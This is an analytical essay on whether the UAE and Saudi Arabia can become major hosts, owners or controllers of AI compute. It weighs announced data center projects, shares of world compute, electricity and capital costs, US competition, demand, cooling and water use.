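# Do cheap energy and capital make the Gulf a compute superpower?

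## What the Gulf is building and what share of the world's compute it would be

Modern AI systems run on specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers, large halls with their own power supply and cooling. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute, and most of it is in the United States. Since 2025 the Gulf monarchies, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, have been trying to host a large part of the compute that will be built next. They can offer cheap gas and solar power, empty land, and money from their sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the combined assets of these funds at more than $5 trillion. The Gulf's largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of the UAE and the United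 States unveiled on May 15, 2025.

A day later, *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the region as "flush with cheap energy and capital" and about to become the next regional AI hub. Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the campus project, has presented AI services as a future Emirati export that could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that this is an estimate of potential reach and that G42 has named no overseas customers. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed AI company Humain, founded in May 2025, plans more than 6 gigawatts. It says the work is on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran, according to *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026)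 in the Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

Whether this would make the Gulf a "compute superpower" depends on whether the phrase means hosting the machines, owning them, or deciding what they compute and for whom. A host gets construction work, a buyer for its electricity and physical control of the site. An owner collects the rent and bears the loss if the chips become obsolete before they pay for themselves. At Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, these roles are divided. The land is Emirati, the chips will probably belong to G42, and the user will be OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's data center directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the compute of the whole campus as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that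 run the largest clouds, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Developers usually give the size of a data center as the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of that power goes to cooling and other overhead, and the rest, called IT power, reaches the computing equipment. The 5 GW "of capacity" in the American announcement could be either total power or IT power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts IT power.

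Power is a poor guide to how much computing a site can do, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. Analysts therefore also count in H100-equivalents, the amount of compute that one Nvidia H100 chip provides. Epoch AI converts other chips into this unit by their highest rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that the result does not perfectly match performance on real workloads. It projects that Stargate UAE will have 253,000 H100-equivalents in its first 200 MW, or about 1,265 per megawatt, and 2.02 million in the full gigawatt. The remaining 800 MW would thus have about 2,210 per megawatt, about 75% more than the first 200 MW, presumably because it will use newer chips.

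### Announced, under construction and running

The planned campus covers 10 square miles and draws on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 builds it and operates it with American companies. At full size, it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Nobody has published a completion date for the full 5 GW. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the phases after the first will probably go to several sites around the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

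Only Stargate UAE has a timetable. G42 is building this 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Reuters put the cost at $30 billion. The first 200 MW are due in 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was still due to start before the end of the year. G42 told Reuters in September that work was progressing as planned, and in late October it still expected a 2026 start but had given no specific date. No report of running chips had appeared by early December.

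Epoch AI's estimate, updated on November 18, 2026, is consistent with that silence, since it lists nothing as running. It expects the first 200 MW in December 2026 at a capital cost of $7.6 billion, and the full gigawatt around January 2028 for $37.9 billion. These dates are uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is from November 16, 2025, more than three months before the war began. It shows two partly built halls and no clear evidence of a third. Epoch based the December 2026 date on a comparison with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which had slipped by more than a year, to December 2026. The Abu Dhabi halls looked three to six months behind it but were going up faster, so Epoch expects both sites to finish together.

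The date for the full gigawatt depends on when eight more halls of 100 MW each are finished. The first two halls took a year and a half to build. If the other eight had all started in December 2025 and taken as long, the cluster would be complete by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch allows for staggered starts and estimates January 2028. If the eight halls have not yet started, building them at the same pace would take until mid-2028 at the earliest, even in parallel.

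Saudi Arabia's target is larger and further from completion. The kingdom aims for 6.6 GW of data centers within a decade, Alexander reports, and Humain has signed agreements toward it. The first agreements, from May 2025, provide for up to 500 MW of AMD systems and 500 MW of Nvidia systems over five years, beginning with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Later agreements cover plans for 1 GW by 2030 with AMD and Cisco and 500 MW with Elon Musk's xAI.

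Construction is proceeding in steps of about 100 MW. Humain and DataVolt had started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, by September 2026, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Humain was still inviting bids for another 100 MW in Riyadh, a contract worth about $1 billion with an option to double the size, MEED reported in *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain has also chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, but on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which means the builder joins before the design is final, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

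Humain's current capacity is less clear. Its chief executive posted photographs of the first Nvidia Blackwell chips arriving in the kingdom in January 2026, and Luma AI, an American company in which Humain is a major investor, said it could now move some of its computing there. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain plans to add up to 84 MW next, or about 27,000 chips, with installation beginning in the last quarter of 2026 and continuing in 2027. The full 84 MW would be a little over 1% of the Saudi target.

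Qatar came last. In December 2025 its state company Qai formed a $20 billion joint venture with the investor Brookfield, which Alexander estimates is enough money for several gigawatts.

The Gulf already had about 1 GW of data centers installed or under construction at the end of 2024, according to an industry association, with about 40% in the UAE and another 40% in Saudi Arabia. G42's subsidiary Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centers, reported 650 MW in operation by October 2025. But the 2024 capacity served mainly conventional cloud computing, such as storage and business software, so it should not be added to a count of AI compute.

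### A ranking that put the UAE second in the world

A much higher estimate of the Gulf's compute has circulated since 2025. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the UAE second in the world, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents against 39.7 million for the United States, and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. TRG, a data center operator, used Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers and credited the UAE with eight clusters, 188,000 chips and 6.4 GW of power.

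The figures are inconsistent. Dividing 23.1 million H100-equivalents by 188,000 chips gives about 123 H100-equivalents per chip, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that the United States licensed for the Gulf in November 2025, each deliver between two and three. Dividing 6.4 GW by the same number of chips gives 34 kilowatts per chip, while an H100 draws less than one. The 6.4 GW is also more than six times what the industry association had counted for the whole Gulf a few months earlier, including sites under construction.

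The most likely explanation is that TRG added planned clusters to existing ones, and that the chip count covers only part of what the compute and power totals cover. The 5 GW campus alone would account for most of the 6.4 GW. The implied density also supports this explanation, at 3,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the UAE against 2,000 in the United States and the 1,265 that Epoch expects from the first halls of Stargate UAE. The UAE's second place is wrong as a ranking of machines in operation, and China's position is another reason to distrust the table. TRG put China seventh, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fiftieth of the Emirati figure. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, uses Epoch's data on who owns the world's chips to estimate that China holds about 5% of all compute by the same measure.

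### Estimating the share

A better estimate needs a world total, which forecasters also disagree about. One starting point is the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), by one of its members, modeled the supply of AI chips for the scenario *AI 2027*. According to the group's figures, as Alexander reports them, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, around 15 GW, and would have 50 GW by 2028. If the American share stays the same, the world total in 2028 would be about 67 GW. Stargate UAE at its full gigawatt would then be 1.5% of that total, and the whole campus 7.5%.

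The 7.5% is a ceiling for that year, not a forecast, since even the first gigawatt may not be complete before 2028. A fixed amount of capacity also becomes a smaller share as the rest of the world builds. Europe 2031 puts global AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and projects around 370 GW by 2031. The same 5 GW would be 1.4% of that total. Even if the UAE and Saudi Arabia both met their targets by then, which is earlier than the Saudi plan requires, their 11.6 GW would be about 3%.

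Before the war, SemiAnalysis forecast that the Middle East would have more than 6 GW of operational data center capacity by 2030, with room for more. That figure covers data centers in general, so it should be compared with the total for all data centers worldwide. Galileo Research's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites the property firm JLL as saying that global data center capacity will rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030. The memo is a weak source, but the order of magnitude is plausible, given that Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts American data centers alone at 31 GW in 2025 and 66 GW in 2027.

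| Gulf capacity | World total | Source of the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 30 GW of AI compute, start of 2026 | Europe 2031 | 0.7% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 67 GW of AI compute, 2028 | AI Futures Project, via Alexander | 1.5% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 67 GW of AI compute, 2028 | AI Futures Project, via Alexander | 7.5% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 370 GW of AI compute, 2031 | Europe 2031 | 1.4% |
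| UAE and Saudi targets, 11.6 GW | 370 GW of AI compute, 2031 | Europe 2031 | 3.1% |
| Middle Eastern data centers of all kinds, 6 GW | 200 GW of all data centers, 2030 | JLL, via Galileo Research | 3% |

As a check on these figures, Europe 2031 also expects all countries outside the United States, China and Europe to hold about 11% of AI compute by the end of the decade. The large announced projects behind that forecast total almost 24 GW, with 8.5 GW in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the rest in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. If the Gulf's share of the 11% matched its share of the announced capacity, it would hold about 4% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be at greater risk of falling through than those in the United States or Europe. Even in the United States, Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60% of the capacity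 scheduled for the next year or two to be ready on time.

Much of the difference between such estimates comes from what each forecaster counts. Alexander found two 2025 estimates of the world's current AI capacity, 15 GW from Brookfield and 44 GW from McKinsey, and he suspects they differ partly because they draw the line between AI compute and ordinary cloud computing in different places. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is 6.7% of Brookfield's total and 2.3% of McKinsey's.

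A country's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the unit. China has about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips need more power for the same work. The Gulf's share should be higher in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts, since its new data centers would hold recent American chips while much of the world's stock is older.

According to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States has 87% of AI compute in 2026 and China has 11%, which conflicts with Alexander's figure of three quarters for the American share. Using the higher American share for 2028 lowers the world total to about 57 GW and raises Stargate UAE's share only from 1.5% to 1.7%. But it leaves just 2%, little more than 1 GW, for all other countries. Stargate UAE alone would take up nearly all of that, so either the campus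 falls well behind schedule or the 2% is too low.

All these percentages measure hosting. Ownership is far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, it will become a sizeable owner outside that group. Gulf investors also hold a good deal abroad. In October 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority were part of a consortium that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator whose 5 GW of capacity equals the planned total for the Abu Dhabi campus. However, investors in such an operator own a share of its buildings and power connections, while its tenants decide what runs inside.

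The Gulf's share is smallest on the third meaning, deciding how the compute is used. According to Patel and colleagues, the chip agreement of May 2025 lets G42 keep a fifth of the imported chips for its own cloud, and the rest go to American companies. If the same split held across the finished campus, G42 would control the use of 1 GW out of 5, and the 7.5% ceiling for 2028 would drop to 1.5%. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's latest order are also for an American customer, which Humain has not named.

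## What cheap power, sovereign money and fast building are worth

Alexander makes the strongest case that the Gulf will be a major host of computing. He argues that it has a combination of advantages that few other countries have. He finished his paper for Rice University's Baker Institute in late February 2026, days before the war began, then added a section on the war but kept his conclusion.

The first advantage is power. Most Gulf electricity comes from domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to power producers well below market prices. New solar power is even cheaper. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded a 1.4 GW solar plant at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the second-lowest price ever, and a wind farm at 1.3 cents, a record low for wind. The second advantage is money. The Gulf states hold $5 trillion in their sovereign funds and sent $313 billion of capital abroad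 in 2024.

The Gulf can also build quickly because a few people make the decisions and the state owns most of the power system. When Abu Dhabi wanted more power for data centers, it reassigned a 5.2 GW solar plant that it had planned for making hydrogen. Karen Young, an energy scholar at Columbia University, says in MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities* that nuclear plants are easier to permit and build in the UAE because funding and decision-making are concentrated. Local opposition is minimal because data centers don't affect the subsidized electricity prices households pay, and political protest is rare. Alexander concedes that the same centralization sometimes leads to wasted capital and sudden policy reversals.

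### The UAE's 3.5% lead

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates what these advantages are worth to a company choosing a site, which Alexander does not do. It models the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. The UAE is the only Gulf state among them, so the results do not apply directly to Saudi Arabia.

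In the model, a hyperscaler pays for the data center out of its own cash flow and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years. For each country, the model combines the costs of construction, equipment, power, staff and taxes with an estimate of when the first chips will run. It adds up twelve years of revenue after costs, plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, and discounts everything to the present at about 6% a year above inflation. The result, called the life cycle value, is roughly $10 billion for a site in the United States. Revenue is the same everywhere, starting at $10 per GB200-hour with the chips in use 70% of the time. For power, the model averages a case where the site waits for a grid connection and a case where it runs on its own gas turbines until the connection arrives.

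The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, or about $350 million for 100 MW. This is the prewar result, and the authors' war scenarios put the UAE behind. They attribute much of the prewar lead to a shorter time to power, the months from a project's approval to its first running chips. They estimate 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States and 42 for Germany, the slowest of the ten.

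A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion received a year later is worth 5.7% less, which is close to the delay's cost of 5.4% of $10 billion. Speed is worth so much because data centers are very profitable in the model. If they turn out less profitable, a delay costs less and cheap power matters more by comparison.

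The lead is also easy to reverse. The United States would come first if its projects took nine months less, and judging by the delay figures, about six months would probably be enough. If they took a year more, it would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

A difference of two months is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The UAE's figure rests largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, which has no chips running yet. The project was announced in May 2025, and 22 months from then is March 2027. For the United States, the paper averages 20 large projects from Epoch AI's data and gets 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. It raises these to 18 and 30 because Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects and because queues for the grid have grown. Those are good reasons, but without the adjustment the American average would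 be 19 months, three fewer than the UAE's. The appendices show the working only for the United States and India, so it is unclear whether the UAE's figure includes a similar adjustment.

Two months are worth about $120 million, a third of the UAE's lead, according to the model's delay figures. The rest presumably comes from lower taxes and building costs. Gulf Construction's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over supply chain* reports construction costs of $9.2 per watt in the UAE and $11.3 in Saudi Arabia, against $15.2 in Tokyo, the most expensive market. These differences have a limited effect because chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Some also cancel out. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that land adds as much as $1.63 per watt to construction costs in the United States, and that water constraints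 add as much as $1.50 in West Asia.

A separate comparison, GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, found no clear advantage. It estimated that a 100 MW data center would cost about the same in total to build and run in the UAE as in the United States. Building costs are higher in the United States, but energy is cheaper. The comparison left out differences in how long it takes to connect to the grid, where the UAE should do best. The two studies are compatible because the UAE's edge over the United States, if it has one, depends heavily on speed.

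### What a cent of electricity is worth

GovAI's finding that American energy is cheaper conflicts with most of what Gulf officials say about energy prices. Amin Nasser, the chief executive of Saudi Aramco, has promised AI companies the cheapest energy in the world.

If cooling and other overhead add 30% to the 1 GW of IT power at a site the size of Stargate UAE, its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to IT power, is 1.3. Running at full load all year, the site would use 11.4 terawatt-hours, so each cent per kWh would add $114 million to its annual power bill. The chips and other IT equipment cost far more. If they make up 70% of Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt and last four years, they lose $6.6 billion of their value each year.

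Published prices imply very different savings. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025) compares 7.7 cents in the UAE with 10.9 in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the full cost of power in the United States at 7.5 cents. In *AI and Energy* (2025), a paper for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues use the official Saudi tariff for cloud computing, 4.8 cents, but note that the government has not yet decided what data centers will pay.

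| Comparison | Gulf price (cents per kWh) | US price (cents per kWh) | Yearly saving for 1 GW | As a share of yearly chip depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi cloud tariff and Texas | 4.8 | 10.9 | $695 million | 10.5% |
| UAE and Texas | 7.7 | 10.9 | $364 million | 5.5% |
| Saudi cloud tariff and Carnegie's US price | 4.8 | 7.5 | $307 million | 4.6% |
| UAE and Carnegie's US price | 7.7 | 7.5 | −$23 million | −0.3% |

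For the UAE, the sources disagree on whether there is any saving. A buyer of a whole gigawatt would also negotiate its own price, which neither side is likely to publish. The table slightly overstates the Gulf's advantage because it uses the same PUE for both places, although cooling takes more power in a hot climate. But even the largest saving, $695 million, would be only about 3% of early revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a new 100 MW site to earn nearly $200 million a month at first, which would be about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt.

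The KAPSARC paper, from Saudi Arabia, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of computing by a little over a tenth. This probably overstates the effect, because the model uses a capital cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Stargate UAE. How heavily customers use the machines matters much more. A unit of computing costs almost seven times as much in a data center that is 10% busy as in one that is 80% busy.

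### Is cheap fuel an advantage or a subsidy?

A low tariff is an advantage for the country only if the power is also cheap to provide, which depends on what else the Gulf could do with the fuel. Ellen Wald, a historian of the Saudi oil industry, told Middle East Eye (*Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch?*) that the kingdom "essentially" pays nothing when it burns its own crude. Production costs less than $10 a barrel. A barrel holds about 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat, so a 40%-efficient power plant makes about 680 kWh of electricity from it. At $10 a barrel, the fuel costs 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

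But if Saudi Arabia could have exported the same barrel for $60, the fuel really costs 8.8 cents per kWh, more than Carnegie's price for finished electricity in the United States. The gigawatt site would burn about 17 million barrels a year, and the Saudi treasury would forgo roughly $840 million a year in export income, after production costs, to give the customer cheap power. That loss is larger than the largest saving in the table.

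This is the worst case, because oil supplies only a little over a third of Saudi electricity. Gas supplies about 60% and is harder to export. Greg Priddy of the Center for the National Interest expects the kingdom to use its new gas at home. He also thinks it could produce another half a million barrels of oil a day for data centers without exporting any less. The forgone income would then be smaller, though the oil would still be used up. Forgone income is also smaller while the war keeps tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Solar power at 1.1 cents is the clearest real advantage, because using sunshine gives up no export income. But solar supplied only about 2% of Saudi electricity in late 2025, and it needs batteries to run a data center at night.

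Who benefits from an electricity subsidy depends on who owns the chips. Customers compare prices worldwide, so an owner with cheap power can charge the usual rate and keep the difference. If Humain owns the chips, most of the income the Saudi state gives up by selling power cheaply returns to it as profit, whereas an American hyperscaler would keep that profit itself.

Saudi Arabia has used cheap energy to attract industry before. According to Middle East Eye, it did well in petrochemicals but has struggled to build heavy manufacturing, for which it also lacked skilled workers. Petrochemical plants use oil and gas as their raw material, so cheap fuel lowers their largest cost. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 5% of an AI data center's revenue, so the success in petrochemicals is a poor guide to whether cheap energy will attract data centers.

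### Money that can go anywhere

Cheap capital would be worth more than cheap power. Lowering the cost of financing $37.9 billion by one percentage point saves $379 million in the first year, as much as cutting the electricity price by 3.3 cents per kWh.

It is less clear that Gulf capital is cheaper. The big technology companies are among the world's safest borrowers, so the Carnegie model uses a rate of only 6% for them. The KAPSARC model uses 10%, though KAPSARC notes that Saudi financing could cost less. A sovereign fund can accept a low return if its government wants a data center, but it then gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Those forgone earnings can be large. For example, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought shares in the AI company Anthropic in March 2024, and their price rose about tenfold over the next two years.

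The Gulf does offer a large amount of money that its owners can commit quickly. Alexander reports that four American hyperscalers planned early in 2026 to spend $650 billion that year and are borrowing heavily to do it. Morgan Stanley, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, expects the hyperscalers' own cash to cover only about half of the $2.9 trillion that data centers will cost through 2029. Gulf funds could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to taking money from undemocratic states, but in 2025 he told staff that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

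But Gulf money can be invested abroad, and much of it has been. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has pledged tens of billions of dollars for American data centers. The Dubai developer Damac has committed at least $20 billion to build 2 GW of them, and another Abu Dhabi fund plans to invest up to $12.5 billion in energy infrastructure, largely to supply such sites. MGX is also helping to build a 1.4 GW campus in France. These investments could make the Gulf states important owners of compute, but they don't increase the amount of compute in the Gulf, and they help its competitors build faster.

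Saudi Arabia's money is also limited. Even before the war, forecasters expected a budget deficit of about 6% of GDP, according to Alexander. The Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain and has about $900 billion in assets, now wants its companies to rely less on the state, according to an adviser cited in Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers. Humain's plan for 1.9 GW by 2030 would cost about $72 billion at Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE. The new fund would cover 3 to 4% of that, before any borrowing against it. If the shares were listed in 2029, most of the spending would still be ahead.

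Abu Dhabi has more to spend relative to its plans, and Alexander thinks the UAE may still run a budget surplus in 2026. Yet G42 is looking for outside capital too. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to secure its supply of chips. If the sale went ahead, the UAE would still host the campus, but American companies would own most of G42, the largest Emirati owner of compute.

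### Opposition in the United States

The Gulf's best prospect may be slower data center construction in the United States. Carnegie Mellon University research cited by Alexander found that data centers may raise electricity prices by 8% nationally and by up to 25% where they are most concentrated. Campaigners have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to stop new construction, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium.

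Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest of these efforts will succeed, but they consider the opposition serious. So far, developers have avoided it by building in friendly states. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the operator received a permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and the first 147 MW were running after 13 months. Abu Dhabi is competing with places like Abilene and has yet to match that pace. If the friendly states also turned against data centers, a one-year delay would set American sites back by more than the UAE's whole present lead.

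Finland, India and Canada would also overtake the United States in the model, so the projects would not necessarily move to the Gulf. The authors favor a coalition of democracies and would rather see data centers go there, so their ranking of the UAE first at least does not reflect their political preferences. They want Washington to work with the Gulf but not depend on it, because of its governments' ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the region's instability. They also warn that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give its hosts some of the leverage that oil exporters have, if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. The UAE and Saudi targets would amount to about 3% of the world total in 2031.

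### Who will rent the machines

All these cost differences are smaller than the uncertainty about demand. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's life cycle value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. So if customers paid 2% less for compute in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, the advantage would disappear. Carnegie tested its assumption of equal revenue against cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips and found that most of the ten countries were within a 10% band. That check is reasonable for the model as a whole but much too coarse to detect a 2% difference.

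Most of the customers known so far are American, and many have Gulf shareholders. Humain has a stake in Luma AI, MGX has invested in OpenAI, and xAI sold a $3 billion stake to Saudi investors in January 2026.

Subsidizing demand may be the most effective use of Gulf money. Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ people in the country. Such a condition ties capital that could go anywhere to a site in the Gulf. It also addresses the largest risk in both models, that the machines will stand idle or earn too little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that subsidizing demand may work better than subsidizing supply, though they are unsure how much the UAE's efforts have achieved.

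How many more customers the Gulf can attract depends on the kind of work. Models can be trained almost anywhere, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Most current uses of finished models can also tolerate the delay of a long cable. For work that needs a faster response, such as live translation or guiding vehicles, the Gulf is well placed to serve the Middle East, Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe, and cables carrying about a fifth of the world's data pass through the region. It is too far from East Asia and Oceania for such work.

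Laws that require data to stay in its home country are a harder limit, because better cables can't overcome them. In January 2026, G42 introduced a "digital embassy" to address this, in which a foreign government keeps legal authority over its data and systems on machines in another country. This would bring in much business only if governments accepted that data in Abu Dhabi can remain under their own law.

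## Heat, water and the electricity grid

A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. In the Gulf, it has to release that heat into air that can exceed 45°C. Cooling uses some of the power it buys, and uses more as the air gets hotter.

### How heat leaves a chip

IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a company press release, cites an estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as 70 household fan heaters. Older servers blow air over their chips, but air carries too little heat for racks this dense, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. A heat exchanger then transfers the liquid's heat to a separate loop of water without mixing the two.

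The second loop carries the heat outdoors, where it can leave in three ways:

- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It needs little power and no water, but it can only bring the loop to within several degrees of the outside air.
- A chiller works like a refrigerator. Its compressor can make water colder than the air, and it uses more electricity the bigger the difference.
- An evaporative cooler lets part of the water evaporate, which takes heat from the rest. Humid air slows evaporation, so this works less well on the Gulf coast in summer than in a dry desert.

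The cooling equipment a site needs depends on how warm the liquid can be when it enters the servers. If the liquid has to be 20°C and the air is 40°C, the site needs chillers. Nvidia's newest servers, the Rubin generation, accept liquid at up to 45°C, according to the company blog post *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026). At that temperature, dry coolers are enough for most of the year, even in Abu Dhabi. On the hottest afternoons, the air is as warm as the liquid should be, so the site also needs chillers or evaporative cooling.

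Rubin is also the first generation cooled entirely by liquid. The first phase of Stargate UAE will use older GB300 chips, which still need some cold air, so its first halls will not get the full benefit of liquid cooling.

### Is heat a barrier?

The average PUE in the Gulf is about 1.8, compared with 1.54 worldwide, according to Uptime Institute figures that Alexander cites, so an average Gulf site uses 17% more electricity for the same computing. But these averages mostly describe older, air-cooled buildings. Alexander reports that liquid cooling can cut cooling power by about 40%. If cooling made up all the overhead, that would lower the Gulf's average PUE from 1.8 to about 1.5.

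Khazna, which builds G42's data centers, is already near that level. Intelligent CIO Middle East gave the company's PUE as 1.4 in 2024, and in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) Khazna's strategy chief put it at "around 1.5, even in extreme conditions". Neither figure is specific to its AI buildings. The closest model for the Abu Dhabi halls is Khazna's Ajman site, which has 20 halls of 5 MW each, according to S&P Global (2025). Data Centre Magazine's *The First Tier-Certified AI Data Centre in MENA* reports that the Uptime Institute has certified the site's liquid-cooled design, but Khazna has not published the site's PUE. The press release on IT Business Net gives 1.18 for modern desert designs in the UAE without naming a building.

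Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center costs $60 million more over its life in a hot climate than in a cool place like Finland. That is 0.6% of the site's value, or about as much as a one-month delay costs. Doubling electricity prices adds $441 million in their model, so the $60 million corresponds to using about 14% more power. They assume a PUE of 1.15 for the United States, which implies about 1.3 for a hot site. The same method gives a cost for the other published PUE figures.

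| PUE | Where the figure comes from | Extra power cost over the life of a 100 MW site | Chips that a 1 GW connection can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Carnegie's assumption for the United States | none | 870 MW |
| 1.18 | New UAE designs, according to the press release | $12 million | 847 MW |
| 1.4 | Khazna, 2024 | $96 million | 714 MW |
| 1.5 | Khazna, 2025 | $134 million | 667 MW |
| 1.8 | Gulf average | $249 million | 556 MW |

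Heat is therefore a modest cost for a well-designed site, as long as the site can get more power. If its grid connection is the limit, every megawatt used for cooling is one less for chips. A 1 GW connection supports about 200 MW less computing at a PUE of 1.5 than at 1.15, and at Carnegie's prices that computing would earn almost $5 billion a year at first. The loss is largest on summer afternoons, when cooling needs the most power and the grid has the least spare capacity.

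Alexander points out that heat has not stopped Singapore from becoming a data center hub. Singapore is humid all year, but it rarely gets much above 33°C, so it is a better precedent for the Gulf's humidity than for its heat. Phoenix, Arizona, has a large data center industry and summers as hot as Abu Dhabi's, though drier.

### Water

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate 1.5 litres for every kWh its chips use. Actual use is higher because cooling towers also have to drain some water before salts build up in it. Alfusaic's *Sustainable Pathways for OpenAI's Stargate UAE* gives an upper figure of 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, or 2.9 litres per kWh. The article is a weak source and wrongly describes the campus as a 5 MW facility, but the figure is plausible as a maximum because it is about twice the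 physical minimum for full evaporation.

In a closed loop with dry coolers, the same water circulates for years. Nvidia's director of data center cooling told Parker that the company's reference design has "zero water consumption".

Nearly all of the UAE's drinking water comes from desalination. Modern plants, which press seawater through membranes, use 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre. The table is based on 4 kWh per cubic metre and on 1 GW of chips running at full load all year, which uses 8.8 TWh.

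| Cooling design for 1 GW | Litres per kWh | Water per year | Electricity to desalinate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop with dry coolers | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Evaporation, physical minimum | 1.5 | 13 million m³ | 52 GWh |
| Evaporation, upper figure | 2.9 | 25.5 million m³ | 102 GWh |

Even the upper figure adds only 1.2% to the chips' electricity use. Evaporation also saves far more power than desalination uses. A chiller in very hot air needs roughly a quarter to a third of a kWh to remove 1 kWh of heat, while desalinating enough water to remove the same heat by evaporation takes about 0.006 kWh.

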